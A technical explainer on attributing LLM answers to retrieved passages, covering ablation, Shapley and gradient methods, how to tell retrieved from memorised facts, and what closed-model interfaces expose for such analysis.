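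The advice about pooling should also apply to retrieved passages, but the advice about the loss mostly doesn't. In context attribution, $p$ is the probability of the generated token. For a one-token answer, changing the loss multiplies the gradient of every context token by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. For a longer answer, it gives more weight to the answer tokens the model gave the highest probability, including filler such as the "to" after "According".

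### Ways to reduce the noise

The simplest remedy is to score larger units. If whole sentences are removed, a full stop gets no score of its own. ContextCite's results with single words support this choice. On 1,000 examples from DROP, a set of reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic, its linear datamodeling score was lower with words than with sentences, meaning that it predicted the effects of random ablations less accurately, though it still matched or beat its competitors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A statement may depend on many separate words, which undermines the assumption that only a few sources matter, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. They expect that single words may need more ablations. Removing words at random also damages the text badly. If each word has an even chance of staying, a ten-word sentence stays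 intact in about one in a thousand ablations.

Larger units lose detail, however. Xiao and colleagues point out that sentence scores are too coarse for someone who wants the source of a particular number, year or name. Grouping can also make the scores look more sensible than they are. Mohammadi repeated the analysis for the model Qwen 3.8 27B with three ways of dividing the flight prompt:

| Units | Share of credit for prices and times | Share if all units scored equally |
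|---|---|---|
| 49 words and line breaks | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| 10 spans, each price or time with its neighbouring words | 40.8% | 40% |
| The 4 prices and times, and everything else as one unit | 64.7% | 80% |

The facts' share of the credit more than triples, but it falls relative to what they would get if credit were divided equally among the units. Most of the apparent improvement comes from having fewer units.

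Contrastive scores cancel influences that favour the generated token and its alternative equally, but they can't cancel the influence of an uninformative token that favours one over the other. Mohammadi's log-odds already compare "A" with "B", but the instruction's final "B." still received the most credit.

MIRAGE filters out filler tokens before attributing the rest, by comparing the model's predictions with and without the context. In the example about the bridge, it would discard "to" and keep "2019". The weak point is the cut-off. MIRAGE's uncalibrated version compares each token with the rest of the same answer, so it will usually select something even if none of the answer depends on the context. A fixed threshold avoids this, but setting one requires labelled examples.

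MIRAGE then discards all but the highest-scoring context tokens. Qi and colleagues found that keeping the top 5% instead of the top three raised agreement with human annotators by about two percentage points with a calibrated first step and by about four without one. But the percentage rule becomes more permissive as the context grows. In a context of 2,000 tokens it keeps 100, and MIRAGE cites any passage that contains at least one of them. If those tokens were scattered at random over ten passages of equal length, MIRAGE would almost certainly cite all ten. A threshold also doesn't help if the ranking is poor. Hannan's top 50 tokens made up 2% to 4% of the prompt and still contained almost none of the flawed code.

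TracLLM's denoising addresses a different kind of noise, which comes from scoring passages in combination. A Shapley value averages the changes a passage makes when passages are added in different orders. If an answer needs two passages, whichever is added first changes little, and this lowers the average for both. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the changes. On Natural Questions with five false passages per question, this raised the precision of TracLLM's Shapley version from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. The gain was slight on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts.

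Denoising works well for finding duplicates. If any one of ten copies is enough for the answer, each copy comes before the other nine in a tenth of all orders, and averaging only the top fifth of the changes raises its score from 0.1 to 0.5. But the scores no longer add up to the total effect of the context, and they are biased upwards. For an irrelevant passage whose changes are normally distributed around zero, the average of the top fifth is 1.4 standard deviations above zero. A passage that supports the answer in some combinations and counts against it in others would appear to support it overall. Denoised scores are therefore better for shortlisting suspicious passages than for measuring how much each contributed.

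### Testing a dull token by removing it

A score on an uninformative token may be faithful, though every clean-up assumes that some scores should be removed. Replacing "or" with an underscore changed Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.06, more than removing any price or travel time did. Deleting function words from the map would have hidden this large effect. In retrieval, it makes more sense to keep the instructions and labels in the map and exclude them only when ranking passages, since they belong to no passage.

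An ablation can test a suspicious score. If a comma in passage A gets a high score for "2019", removing the comma and using forced scoring shows how much the probability of "2019" falls. Doing the same with several low-scoring commas provides a comparison. If the high-scoring comma has no more effect than the others, its score was probably an error. However, the test can miss a comma's effect when other text can fill the same role, because removing either one alone would then change little.

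A token's score also depends on what replaces it. Mohammadi replaced words with underscores but simply deleted commas, because an underscore next to "$200" would have merged with the price. Trying two or three replacements shows whether the effect comes from losing the original token or from using an odd replacement.

Yu and colleagues caution that a token's score in their method does not equal the effect of deleting that token, because the model's internal state at each position also carries information from earlier text. Methods that use attention weights or other internal states have the same problem. To check a full stop's score, it is therefore worth deleting the full stop and the sentence before it in separate tests. If only deleting the sentence changes the answer, the score probably reflected the sentence.

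Even a confirmed effect may hold only for one wording. Mohammadi inserted "only" before "$200", which raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then tried the same insertion in 1,024 versions of the prompt, made by combining ten small changes of wording and format. The word raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, and its average effect was almost zero. The original effect was real, so an explanation of that one answer should include it, but it doesn't show that putting "only" before a price generally makes the model more likely to choose that option.

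Low scores need the same check. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, but the sentence received only about 1% of the credit. It changed how the model responded to the prices and travel times, and most of that effect was credited to other words.

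## When the answer does not depend on the retrieved text

A passage can score near zero because it is irrelevant to the answer, because another passage repeats it, or because the model already learned the fact during training. Leave-one-out gives much the same score in all three cases, so telling them apart takes extra measurements.

### Adding a run with no context

The most useful extra measurement is the probability of the original answer when the prompt contains the question but no passages. Comparing it with the probability under the full context gives the total effect of retrieval:

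$$\text{Total}(C) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid \varnothing, Q)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty context. Forced scoring needs one forward pass for the second term. If the total effect is large, the model needed something in the context, so a passage that scores near zero must be either irrelevant or repeated elsewhere. One more pass, with that passage as the only one in the prompt, shows which. A repeated passage raises the answer's probability by itself, and an irrelevant one does not.

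Now suppose that the model learned the bridge's year in training. It gives "2019" a probability of 0.95 with all three passages and 0.93 with none, so the total effect is ln(0.95 / 0.93), or about 0.02. The table compares this case with two others, in which the model doesn't know the year and gives it a probability of only 0.05 without the passages. All the numbers are invented:

| Case | Total effect | Leave-one-out score | Effect of the passage alone |
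|---|---|---|---|
| Passage C, irrelevant | 2.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Passage A, with a copy elsewhere in the context | 2.89 | 0.00 | 2.87 |
| Passage A, year already known | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These measurements can show that the model could produce an answer without the retrieved text, but not which passage contains that answer. In the third case, the trout passage would score 0.00 in the last two columns, which is hard to distinguish from 0.02. Finding the supporting passage requires a corroborative test, which compares the passages with the answer.

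A small total effect can also result from two large effects that cancel. If one passage gives the year as 2019 and another as 2018, "2019" may be about as probable with both passages as with neither. The passages' leave-one-out scores would then be large and have opposite signs, so the separate scores are worth checking before concluding that the context had no effect.

The problem should be worst for well-known facts. Earlier research cited by Abbas and colleagues found that models can answer questions about popular subjects from memory, but not questions about obscure ones. The problem should therefore be less severe for a company's internal documents than for Wikipedia articles about famous people.

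### Shares of almost nothing

Software often divides each score by the sum of the scores to show users percentages. In the example with the known year, suppose the leave-one-out scores are 0.018 for passage A, 0.002 for B and 0.001 for C. Passage A then gets 0.018 / 0.021, or 86% of the credit. When the model needed passage A, the passage scored 1.79 and got 99% of the credit. Its score is now lower by a factor of about 100, but its share is only 13 percentage points lower.

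Readers who see an 86% share may think that the answer came mostly from passage A, although the whole context raised the answer's probability by only two percentage points. Showing the total effect next to the shares would prevent this. Exact Shapley values add up to the total effect, so anyone who has them can calculate it before converting them to shares. Gradient norms don't add up to the total effect or a comparable quantity, and because they are never negative, they can always be converted to shares.

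Rankings also leave out the size of the effect. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* compares a retriever's ranking of ten passages with a ranking by their influence on the answer, estimated with Shapley values. The experiments combined two retrievers with three answering models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, on three sets of 100 or 200 questions. Depending on the combination, the retriever's top passage was not among the three most influential for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions, a failure the paper calls "wasted retrieval". The most influential passage came from outside the retriever's top three for 15.0% to 83.0% of questions, a failure it calls "noise distraction".

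If the influence ranking were random, both figures would be 70%. The highest figures come from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages, where the two smaller models scored between 72% and 83%. Their rankings therefore agreed with the retriever's no better than random ones would. The models may have ignored good passages, or they may have already known many of the answers, which would leave the ten influence scores tiny and in an almost arbitrary order. The passages also came from the page about each subject and may have repeated one another.

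The rankings can't be pure noise. Among PopQA answers that contained a correct label, high agreement between the two rankings was more than twice as common as low agreement. On QAMPARI, it was more than four times as common. Still, the percentages combine passages the model disregarded with passages it didn't need. Separating the questions by total effect would show how much of the mismatch is a fault in the system. The passages also averaged only 50 to 90 words, so the figures may differ for longer documents.

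Some methods also attribute part of the answer to the model's own knowledge. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025) divides answers about software vulnerabilities among three sources. For one vulnerability, it attributes 26% of the answer to what the model learned in training, 13% to the question and 61% to the retrieved documents. The method checks whether the vectors that represent the answer's tokens inside the model are weighted sums of those for the retrieved text. If they are, the answer adds little to the retrieved text.

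It relies on the model's early layers, where a token's representation still depends mostly on which token it is. The 61% therefore probably reflects vocabulary that the answer shares with the documents. A model that answered from its training alone could get a similar figure if it used the same technical terms.

### What the model does without its passages

The total effect of the passages depends on how the prompt is worded when they are removed. Many systems instruct the model to answer only from the context, which makes no sense when there isn't one. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model given no passages and a different instruction answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six percentage points more than with normally retrieved passages. With the original instruction and three passages that were true but off topic, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It could plainly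 have answered many of the questions without the passages, but it followed the instruction to use only the context.

Suppose the bridge system has such an instruction, and replacing passage A with an off-topic passage lowers the probability of "2019" from 0.95 to 0.01. Passage A gets a score of 4.55, even though the model already knew the year. The score correctly measures A's effect, since the system would have declined to answer without A. But it doesn't show whether A supplied the year or only allowed the model to give a year it remembered. Changing the year in A to 2017 and asking again would help distinguish these cases, because if the model then answers "2017", it took the year from the passage.

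Removing every passage and adapting the instruction measures what the model can answer from memory, while keeping the instruction and substituting off-topic passages measures what the system would have done if retrieval had failed. The first method changes the instruction as well as the passages, as *In RAG We Trust?* acknowledges about its own comparison, so part of the measured effect may come from the new instruction.

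Forced scoring is sensitive to exact wording, which also affects the no-context comparison. Fayyazi and colleagues point out that "malicious commit" and "backdoor commit" can describe the same tampering with software, yet a model may give them quite different probabilities. If a retrieved document supplied only the wording, the comparison overstates how much the answer depended on the context. Generating a fresh answer without the passages and comparing the facts avoids this problem.

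### Two views of what a low score should mean

When a passage supports the answer but the model did not rely on it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept a near-zero score for that passage, although they admit that users may find the score unintuitive. Trinh and colleagues regard such a score as an error.

Trinh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks whether `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a data-handling library. The retrieved documentation confirms that it does, but gets a low attribution score because the model had already learned this in training. They also worry that training methods that reward models for citations with high attribution scores could teach them to leave out sources for what they learned in training.

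Removing a passage can test whether its text contributed to the response. Trinh and colleagues check whether the answer is correct to judge whether the passage's knowledge contributed, regardless of where the model got that knowledge. They call a passage necessary if removing it makes the answer wrong, and sufficient if the model still answers correctly when it sees only that passage or a small group of passages that includes it.

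These definitions don't work well when the model can answer correctly without the retrieved text. In the bridge example, passage A isn't necessary, because the model answers "2019" without it. Every passage is sufficient, even the one about trout, because the model answers correctly whichever passage it is given. Trinh and colleagues avoid this by measuring necessity and sufficiency on a version of the model that has not been trained on the relevant text. This works in an experiment, but someone using an ordinary model has no such version.

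Showing users more than one number resolves much of the disagreement. If the programmer saw a low causal score, a high probability for the answer without the context, and a separate check that the passage supports the answer, they could conclude that the model could answer without the documentation and that the documentation confirms the answer.

A near-zero ablation score shows that the model did not need the passage to produce its answer, but the model may still have used it. Someone who knows a phone number by heart might read it off a card anyway, even though they would dial the same number without the card. Ablation alone therefore does not establish what Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe, a model that has learned a fact and does not rely on the context.

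### Teaching a model the answers

To test their claim, Trinh and colleagues needed to know which facts a model had learned. They wrote 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six labelled segments of text. Three segments came from a collection they then trained the model on, and three from a collection they held back from training. Another model, GPT-4o, joined the six segments into one continuous document.

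Trinh and colleagues used the same three models and four attribution methods as in their other tests. They added the new knowledge by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of text. Accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. They then compared the attribution scores from before and after fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, as expected if knowledge in the weights replaces the effect of the passages. TokenShapley's scores, which don't depend on the answer's probability, changed only slightly.

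The rankings changed as well. Trinh and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings before and after with rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the four methods and three models. With their settings, two random rankings of six segments would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest scores were only slightly above chance.

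Trinh and colleagues take this change in ranking as evidence that the methods are unreliable, because they hold that a segment which contributes to an answer should do so whether or not the model has also learned the fact. On the causal view, the ranking should change because the fine-tuned model is a different model, whose answer depends on different segments. The experiment also lacks a control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would help under either view by showing how much the rankings change from fine-tuning alone.

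A second test measured whether attribution scores could distinguish the two kinds of segment. Trinh and colleagues kept only the questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context and the original model could not. They then used each method's scores to label each segment "in-weight" (from the training collection) or "in-context" (any other segment). TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B had the best result, 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

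The conversion rules partly explain the poor result, because they use only relative scores and so treat a segment's effect as large even when all the effects are close to zero. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counts as in-context if its share of the total score is at least average. In the bridge example with the known year, passage A's share is 86% and the average is 33%, so the rule would label it in-context even though the model had learned the year. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule divides each score by the highest one, so it always labels the top segment in-context, however well the model knows the answer.

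Better rules would not have helped much, however. Trinh and colleagues also tried every possible cut-off on the scores for the two 8-billion-parameter models, and the results stayed close to chance. A more basic problem is that the labels record which collection a segment came from, not whether the model used it. The fine-tuned model could answer all these questions with no context, so removing a segment of either kind should change little, and near-zero scores for both would be correct. The result is good evidence that a low score cannot show whether a passage was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the scores misrepresent what the answer depended on.

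Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for the original training. With fine-tuning, researchers know what they added and can test the model before and after, which they can't do with the undisclosed training data of most public models. But Trinh and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, using a narrow collection of text. In the original training, a popular fact may appear thousands of times in different wordings, and the model may store and recall it differently from a fact added by fine-tuning. The models had also learned some of the material beforehand, since they scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Trinh and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with other fine-tuning methods.

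### Looking for the source inside the model

If removing text can't show whether a fact in the answer came from the retrieved text or from the model's training, the model's internal state might. Brink, Boer and Ulmer tested this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* by training a probe, which is a simple classifier, on a model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each token.

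The researchers first took names from Wikipedia passages and asked the model about each one without the passage. If the model produced the name for any of three prompts, they counted it as known and deleted it from the passage, so that the model had to remember it. Otherwise, they left it in, so that the model had to read it. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On held-out examples, the best probes reached an F1 of 0.95 to 0.96, averaged over the two sources. Classifiers that saw only the passage's text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone was enough to identify some of the answers but not most of them.

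When the researchers paired facts the model could recall with unrelated passages, the probe labelled 92% of the answers as recalled, so it was not simply detecting whether the prompt contained a passage. When the model could recall the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe labelled 87.1% of the answers as taken from the passage. If those latter labels are right, models often take facts from a passage that they could have recalled, and many near-zero ablation scores belong to passages the model did use.

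The 87.1% is open to doubt because, in the training examples, the passage contained the answer whenever the correct label was "read" and never when it was "remembered". The probe might therefore have learned to recognise an answer that matches the passage, which would produce the same result even if the model had relied on memory. When Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the performance of their linear probe fell to 0.72. This is well above chance, so the probe detects more than matching text, but the drop suggests that matching text is part of what it detects.

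Another test used passages that contradict what the model learned in training, so the answer shows whether it came from the passage or from training. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 without being trained on such conflicts, while an earlier probe designed for them scored 0.64 to 0.76. Each model needs its own probe, and the method works best when the answer is a name.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, also compare internal states, but with and without the passage. They use the term "attribution blind spot" for the fact that an answer read from the context and one recalled from memory can be identical. At each selected layer $\ell$, they take the hidden state at the last token with the passage, $h^c_\ell$, and without it, $h^0_\ell$. They reduce the difference to one number:

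$$\text{shift}_\ell = \langle h^c_\ell - h^0_\ell,\; v_\ell \rangle$$

where $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most and the angle brackets stand for an inner product. A classifier then uses these numbers, along with a few measures of how the output changed, to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

On nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this method separated the two groups of passages with scores of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures based on the probability of the passage's text scored only 0.55 to 0.60, and the gradient norm scored at chance. Removing the measures of output change barely affected the scores, so nearly all of the signal came from the hidden states.

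The choice of passages makes this result hard to interpret. The passages treated as training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. The models all came out in 2024, so they had probably seen much of the later text too, and the classifier may have learned to tell older text from newer. Most of the signal remained after the two groups were matched by topic, but that matching would not remove a difference in date.

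The method scored 0.48 to 0.55 on another benchmark, MIMIR. Yu, Xing and colleagues attribute this failure to a difference in where MIMIR's two groups came from. But both groups come from the same Wikipedia collection, so the method may equally have failed because there was no difference in date to detect.

Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect result would not identify the source of a particular answer. A model can take an answer from the passage in front of it even if that passage was in its training data, and it can remember a fact it learned elsewhere when the passage is new to it. Brink and colleagues address this question more directly by arranging their examples so that only one source could provide the answer.

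### A sentence that MIRAGE credited to no passage

MIRAGE, the gradient method that first identifies answer tokens that depend on the context, can leave a sentence without any source. Qi and colleagues give an example in which someone asks why a library book sets off the alarm if nobody has checked it out. The model Zephyr β wrote that false alarms "can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad" and cited the third retrieved document, which is about home security systems and explains that the owner can stop the siren by entering a code on a keypad. An entailment model classified the sentence as supported by that document, but MIRAGE did not attribute it to any document.

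Qi and colleagues think MIRAGE was right. The document describes stopping an alarm that has already gone off, but the sentence is about preventing one, so they think the other two methods made an error because the wording is similar. When they ran the model again, it wrote that a person can cancel the alarm by giving a password at the keypad, and MIRAGE attributed this version to the third document.

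As they show, the document doesn't support the first sentence, but the model may still have written that sentence because it misread the document. The sentence's topic suggests that it did. Libraries don't normally ask borrowers to enter a code on a keypad, and it is hard to see why the model would mention a keypad unless a retrieved document had.

MIRAGE could have missed that influence in two ways. It removes the context but keeps the earlier part of the answer, so a passage that shaped the earlier sentences may seem to have little effect on this one. It also selects only tokens that depend heavily on the context compared with the rest of the answer, so a moderate effect can fall below the cut-off. Removing the third document and generating several new answers would be a better test. If nearly all of them left out the keypad, the document was probably its source.

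## What each method needs and what closed models provide

Anyone who can send a prompt and read the reply can run leave-one-out by removing the home-security document and asking about the library alarm again. Running MIRAGE on the same answer requires the model's parameters, which providers of closed models don't release. Other methods need some of the model's probabilities but none of its parameters.

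### Four levels of access

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, distinguish white-box methods, which use gradients or attention weights, from grey-box methods, which use output probabilities, and black-box methods, which use only text. For leave-one-out, the grey-box group needs splitting in two, because an interface may report probabilities for text the model writes without reporting them for text the user supplies. This gives four levels:

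- Text only: the user sends a prompt and receives a reply.
- Probabilities of generated tokens: the reply comes with the log-probability of each token, and usually those of a few alternatives the model could have written instead.
- Forced scoring: the user supplies a response and receives the log-probability of each of its tokens.
- Internal values: the user can compute gradients and read attention weights and hidden states.

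The table gives the lowest level that each method needs:

| Method | Lowest level of access |
|---|---|
| Removing or altering passages and generating a new answer | Text only |
| Leave-one-out for an answer of one token | Probabilities of generated tokens |
| Leave-one-out for a longer answer | Forced scoring |
| ContextCite, Kernel SHAP, TracLLM | Forced scoring |
| ARC-JSD, first step of MIRAGE | Forced scoring, with probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
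| Gradient norm, integrated gradients, contrastive gradients, second step of MIRAGE | Internal values |
| AT2, probes on hidden states | Internal values |

Some methods can work with less access than the table lists if they measure something simpler. A Shapley value can use any measure of the answer. The example with three duplicate passages measured whether the model answered "2019", which requires only the answer's text. ARC-JSD can work with a short list of alternative tokens if software groups all the unlisted tokens into one. Grouping cannot raise the divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full value.

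### Does attribution fail for closed models?

Some argue that attribution fails for closed models because attribution methods need gradients or probabilities, and closed models provide neither.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, rightly rule out gradient methods when the user has no access to a model's internals. The user can't estimate a gradient from outside by making a tiny change to the input and measuring the effect, because a commercial interface accepts text, not embeddings. As Rauba and colleagues point out, the smallest available change is to swap a token for its nearest neighbour. In passage A, the nearest neighbour of "2019" might be "2018", which would change the fact itself.

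Closed models have also limited research on gradient methods. Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA because they knew of no other open dataset with human judgements of retrieval-based answers from a publicly accessible model. Another candidate dataset used answers from Google's PaLM, whose internals they could not access. The obstacle was permission, since Google's staff could have computed those gradients.

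Exact leave-one-out doesn't need the model's parameters, but it needs the probability of the original response with a passage removed. If the model writes a different response without the passage, the probabilities of the new text don't give the probability of the original. Sampling many responses and counting how often the original appears can estimate that probability only for short responses, because the exact wording of a long one almost never recurs. Asking the model to repeat the original response doesn't help, because the resulting probabilities would mostly measure how reliably it copies.

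A provider can offer forced scoring without releasing a model's parameters. CAPPr, a software library, scores supplied completions through OpenAI's text-completion interface. It works only with models on that interface, except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Whether outsiders can run leave-one-out on a closed model therefore depends on what its provider offers.

Ablation that generates a new answer needs only text, so it works without access to the model's weights. If removing passage A repeatedly changes the answer from "2019" to "the passages don't say", A had a causal effect on the answer. Qi and colleagues call access to the weights a "strict but necessary requirement" for an accurate picture of how a model used its context. That may be right if "used" refers to the computation inside the model, but it is too strong for contributive attribution, which concerns what the model would have written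 without a source.

### What the interfaces return

OpenAI withholds token probabilities from its leading models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, developers must leave out the settings that request log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning here means text that the model writes for itself before it answers. Some models don't allow developers to turn it off:

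| Model | Can developers turn reasoning off? | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. It probably belongs with the first two. TrustList's directory entry for the November 17, 2026 release, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the interface rejects requests to turn the model's reasoning off. If the rule for GPT-6 still applies, the model returns no token probabilities.

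Where OpenAI does return log-probabilities, they cover only some of the alternative tokens. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer successfully requested 20 alternatives per token from gpt-4.1-nano, a small model from April 2025 that doesn't reason before answering. In September 2026, *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference for its main interface, described the option as adding log-probabilities to the assistant's messages. This doesn't provide forced scoring, which requires probabilities for a supplied text rather than one the model has just written.

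Support also varies by model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for another of its interfaces, warns that the available settings can differ between models, especially newer reasoning models. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that most of the GPT-5 series rejected requests for log-probabilities, but that GPT-5.1 accepted them. If they asked GPT-5.1 for alternatives without setting a second option, the request succeeded but returned no probabilities. It is therefore worth sending a test request to the exact model before planning an attribution study around it.

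In 2025, Google's own interface could return log-probabilities for some Gemini models, while Anthropic's interface for Claude did not. Availability also depends on how a model is accessed. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through a version of Google's interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and got an error. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this version did not yet support them.

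### Reading a score from the first token

When the answer is one token long, the probabilities of generated tokens are enough to compute an exact leave-one-out score. The first token's probability depends only on the prompt, so software can remove a passage, generate one token and look up the original answer among the alternatives. Suppose "2019" is a single token with a probability of 0.90 when passage A is in the prompt. Without passage A, the model writes "2018" with a probability of 0.60, and "2019" is listed among the alternatives at 0.15. Passage A's score is then ln(0.90 / 0.15), or 1.79, the same as with forced scoring.

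An outsider can use the same method to recover the score for several tokens, up to and including the first one that differs from the original answer. Suppose the model splits the year into "20" and "19" and, with the full context, gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80. Without passage A, it writes "20", with probability 0.90, and then "18". The text before the second token is still the same as in the original answer, so the list at that position gives a valid probability for "19", say 0.10. The score is ln(0.76 / 0.09), or about 2.13. Later probabilities can't be used because they depend on a text that contains "18" instead of "19".

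This favours very short answers. If the model begins with "The bridge reopened in", the first token is "The", and its probability gives almost no information about the passages. A developer can ask for the year alone or offer lettered options, but the scores then describe the model's behaviour under that instruction. Mohammadi's flight prompt, which also asked for a letter, showed that the labels themselves can have a large influence.

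The original token may also drop off the list. If the list has 20 alternatives and "2019" isn't among them, its probability is at most 1/21, because each of the 20 listed tokens is at least as probable. With an original probability of 0.90, passage A's score must then be at least ln(0.90 × 21), or about 2.9. This lower bound doesn't give the exact score, but it is high enough to show that A clearly mattered.

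*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rule, which can hide such an effect. It masks one prompt token at a time and compares the output's log-probabilities before and after. For GPT-3.5, which returned only the most probable tokens, it sets the log-probability of a missing token to zero. A log-probability of zero means a probability of 1, so the rule, taken literally, treats a token that has become too improbable to list as certain. In the bridge example, the rule would give passage A a score of ln(0.90) − 0, or −0.11, as though A had counted slightly against the answer. *PromptExp* also compares the two outputs position by position, even after their wording has diverged.

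These choices may help explain why their log-probability method did worse than a simpler one that compares the meanings of the old and new replies. The test probably also favored the simpler method. The model classified sentences by replying "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", and the researchers counted how often replacing the top-scoring words changed that reply. The simpler method detects such changes directly, so its success is weak evidence that probabilities add nothing.

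### Reasoning between the passage and the answer

Models that reason before answering complicate the score itself. If $z$ is the reasoning, the probability of a response is an average over everything the model might have written first:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_z p(z \mid C, Q)\; p(R \mid C, Q, z)$$

Once the model's reasoning has settled on a year, the answer is nearly certain. Suppose the model gives "2019" a probability of 0.99 whenever passage A is present. Without A, its reasoning reaches 2019 in 3 of 20 runs, and it then gives that answer a probability of 0.99. In the other 17 runs, it gives 2019 a probability of 0.01. The average without A is 0.157, so passage A's score is ln(0.99 / 0.157), or 1.84. A single run without A would give a score of either 0 or 4.6, depending on whether its reasoning reached 2019. Even if the provider returned the answer's token probabilities, a user would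 still have to average them over many runs.

Holding the reasoning fixed would measure only passage A's direct effect and miss most of its influence, as in the example of the age calculated from a birth year. Tracing the influence back through the reasoning would recover A's role, but requires the text of the reasoning.

OpenAI doesn't provide the text of its models' reasoning. A guide by Vstorm notes that the reasoning tokens take up space in the model's context but don't appear in the response. As of September 2026, OpenAI could return them in encrypted form, which lets a developer pass them back in a later turn but not read them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the model considered a retrieved passage and rejected it or never referred to it.

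Generating new answers avoids most of this difficulty. The model produces new reasoning with each answer, so comparing answers captures the passage's whole effect, whether direct or through the reasoning. However, the results are also more random. OpenAI tells developers to leave out temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, when reasoning is on. Developers therefore can't lower it to make the output more repeatable, and a comparison needs several runs with the passage and several without.

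### When the provider runs the search

In the cases so far, the developer holds the retrieved passages and can delete any of them. Providers also offer hosted search, in which their own service searches the web or the developer's files and adds the results to the model's context.

How much of the retrieved material the developer can see depends on the tool. For file search, OpenAI's reference from September 2026 lists an option that returns each result's file name, relevance score and retrieved text. For web search, a similar option returns the sources. The reference also names an option for web-search results but doesn't describe what they contain. A list of web pages is much less useful for ablation than the retrieved passages, because a page may be thousands of words long and the model may have received only a few sentences of it.

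A developer may be able to see a passage without being able to remove it from the context. The developer could delete the file from the collection and ask again, but the search tool might return the next-best match in its place. If a newspaper article that also gives 2019 replaces passage A, the answer stays the same. This is a sensible test of how the whole system would behave without the file, but it doesn't give passage A's leave-one-out score, which requires the rest of the context to stay the same. Removing a web result is harder because the developer can't delete other people's pages, and a repeated search may return different ones. If the model searches several times, removing an early result can also change what it searches for next.

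When the interface returns the retrieved text, the developer can copy it into an ordinary prompt, turn off the search tool and remove passages from that prompt. The copied prompt won't match the original exactly, because the service may add instructions or arrange the passages differently. The developer should first check that the model still gives the original answer with every passage present. Otherwise, the scores will explain a different answer.

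### Why providers withhold access, and the case for more

Token probabilities make a model easier to copy. A list of 20 alternatives at each position shows how the model ranked tokens that don't appear in a plain-text reply, which is useful for training an imitation. Probabilities can also expose parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only queries to the public interface. Dong and colleagues mention that attackers can also use gradients or output scores to extract raw data.

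When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, it explained in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it hid their reasoning because of the user experience, its competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. Its reasons for withholding the probabilities of the final answer are less clear. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer guesses that the reported probabilities had long been altered to conceal details such as special tokens, and that OpenAI stopped providing this altered version.

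Qi and colleagues support their own requirement by citing *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send prompts may miss failures that they could find with access to gradients and internal activations, or by training the model further. They also want auditors to see documentation and training details. To limit the risk of leaks, they propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the developer's premises or run approved analyses through a special interface. A provider could then give auditors access to its parameters without making them public.

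Their argument is strongest for audits that search for rare and dangerous behaviour, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. Explaining one answer is a narrower task that needs less access. Forced scoring would be enough for leave-one-out and ContextCite, and the provider could run the calculation itself and return one number per passage. An attacker could still rebuild the model's probabilities by scoring many possible continuations, but rounding the scores and limiting the number of requests would make this slower. Users would also have to trust the provider's calculation, although they could check a sample of high-scoring passages by removing them and generating new answers.

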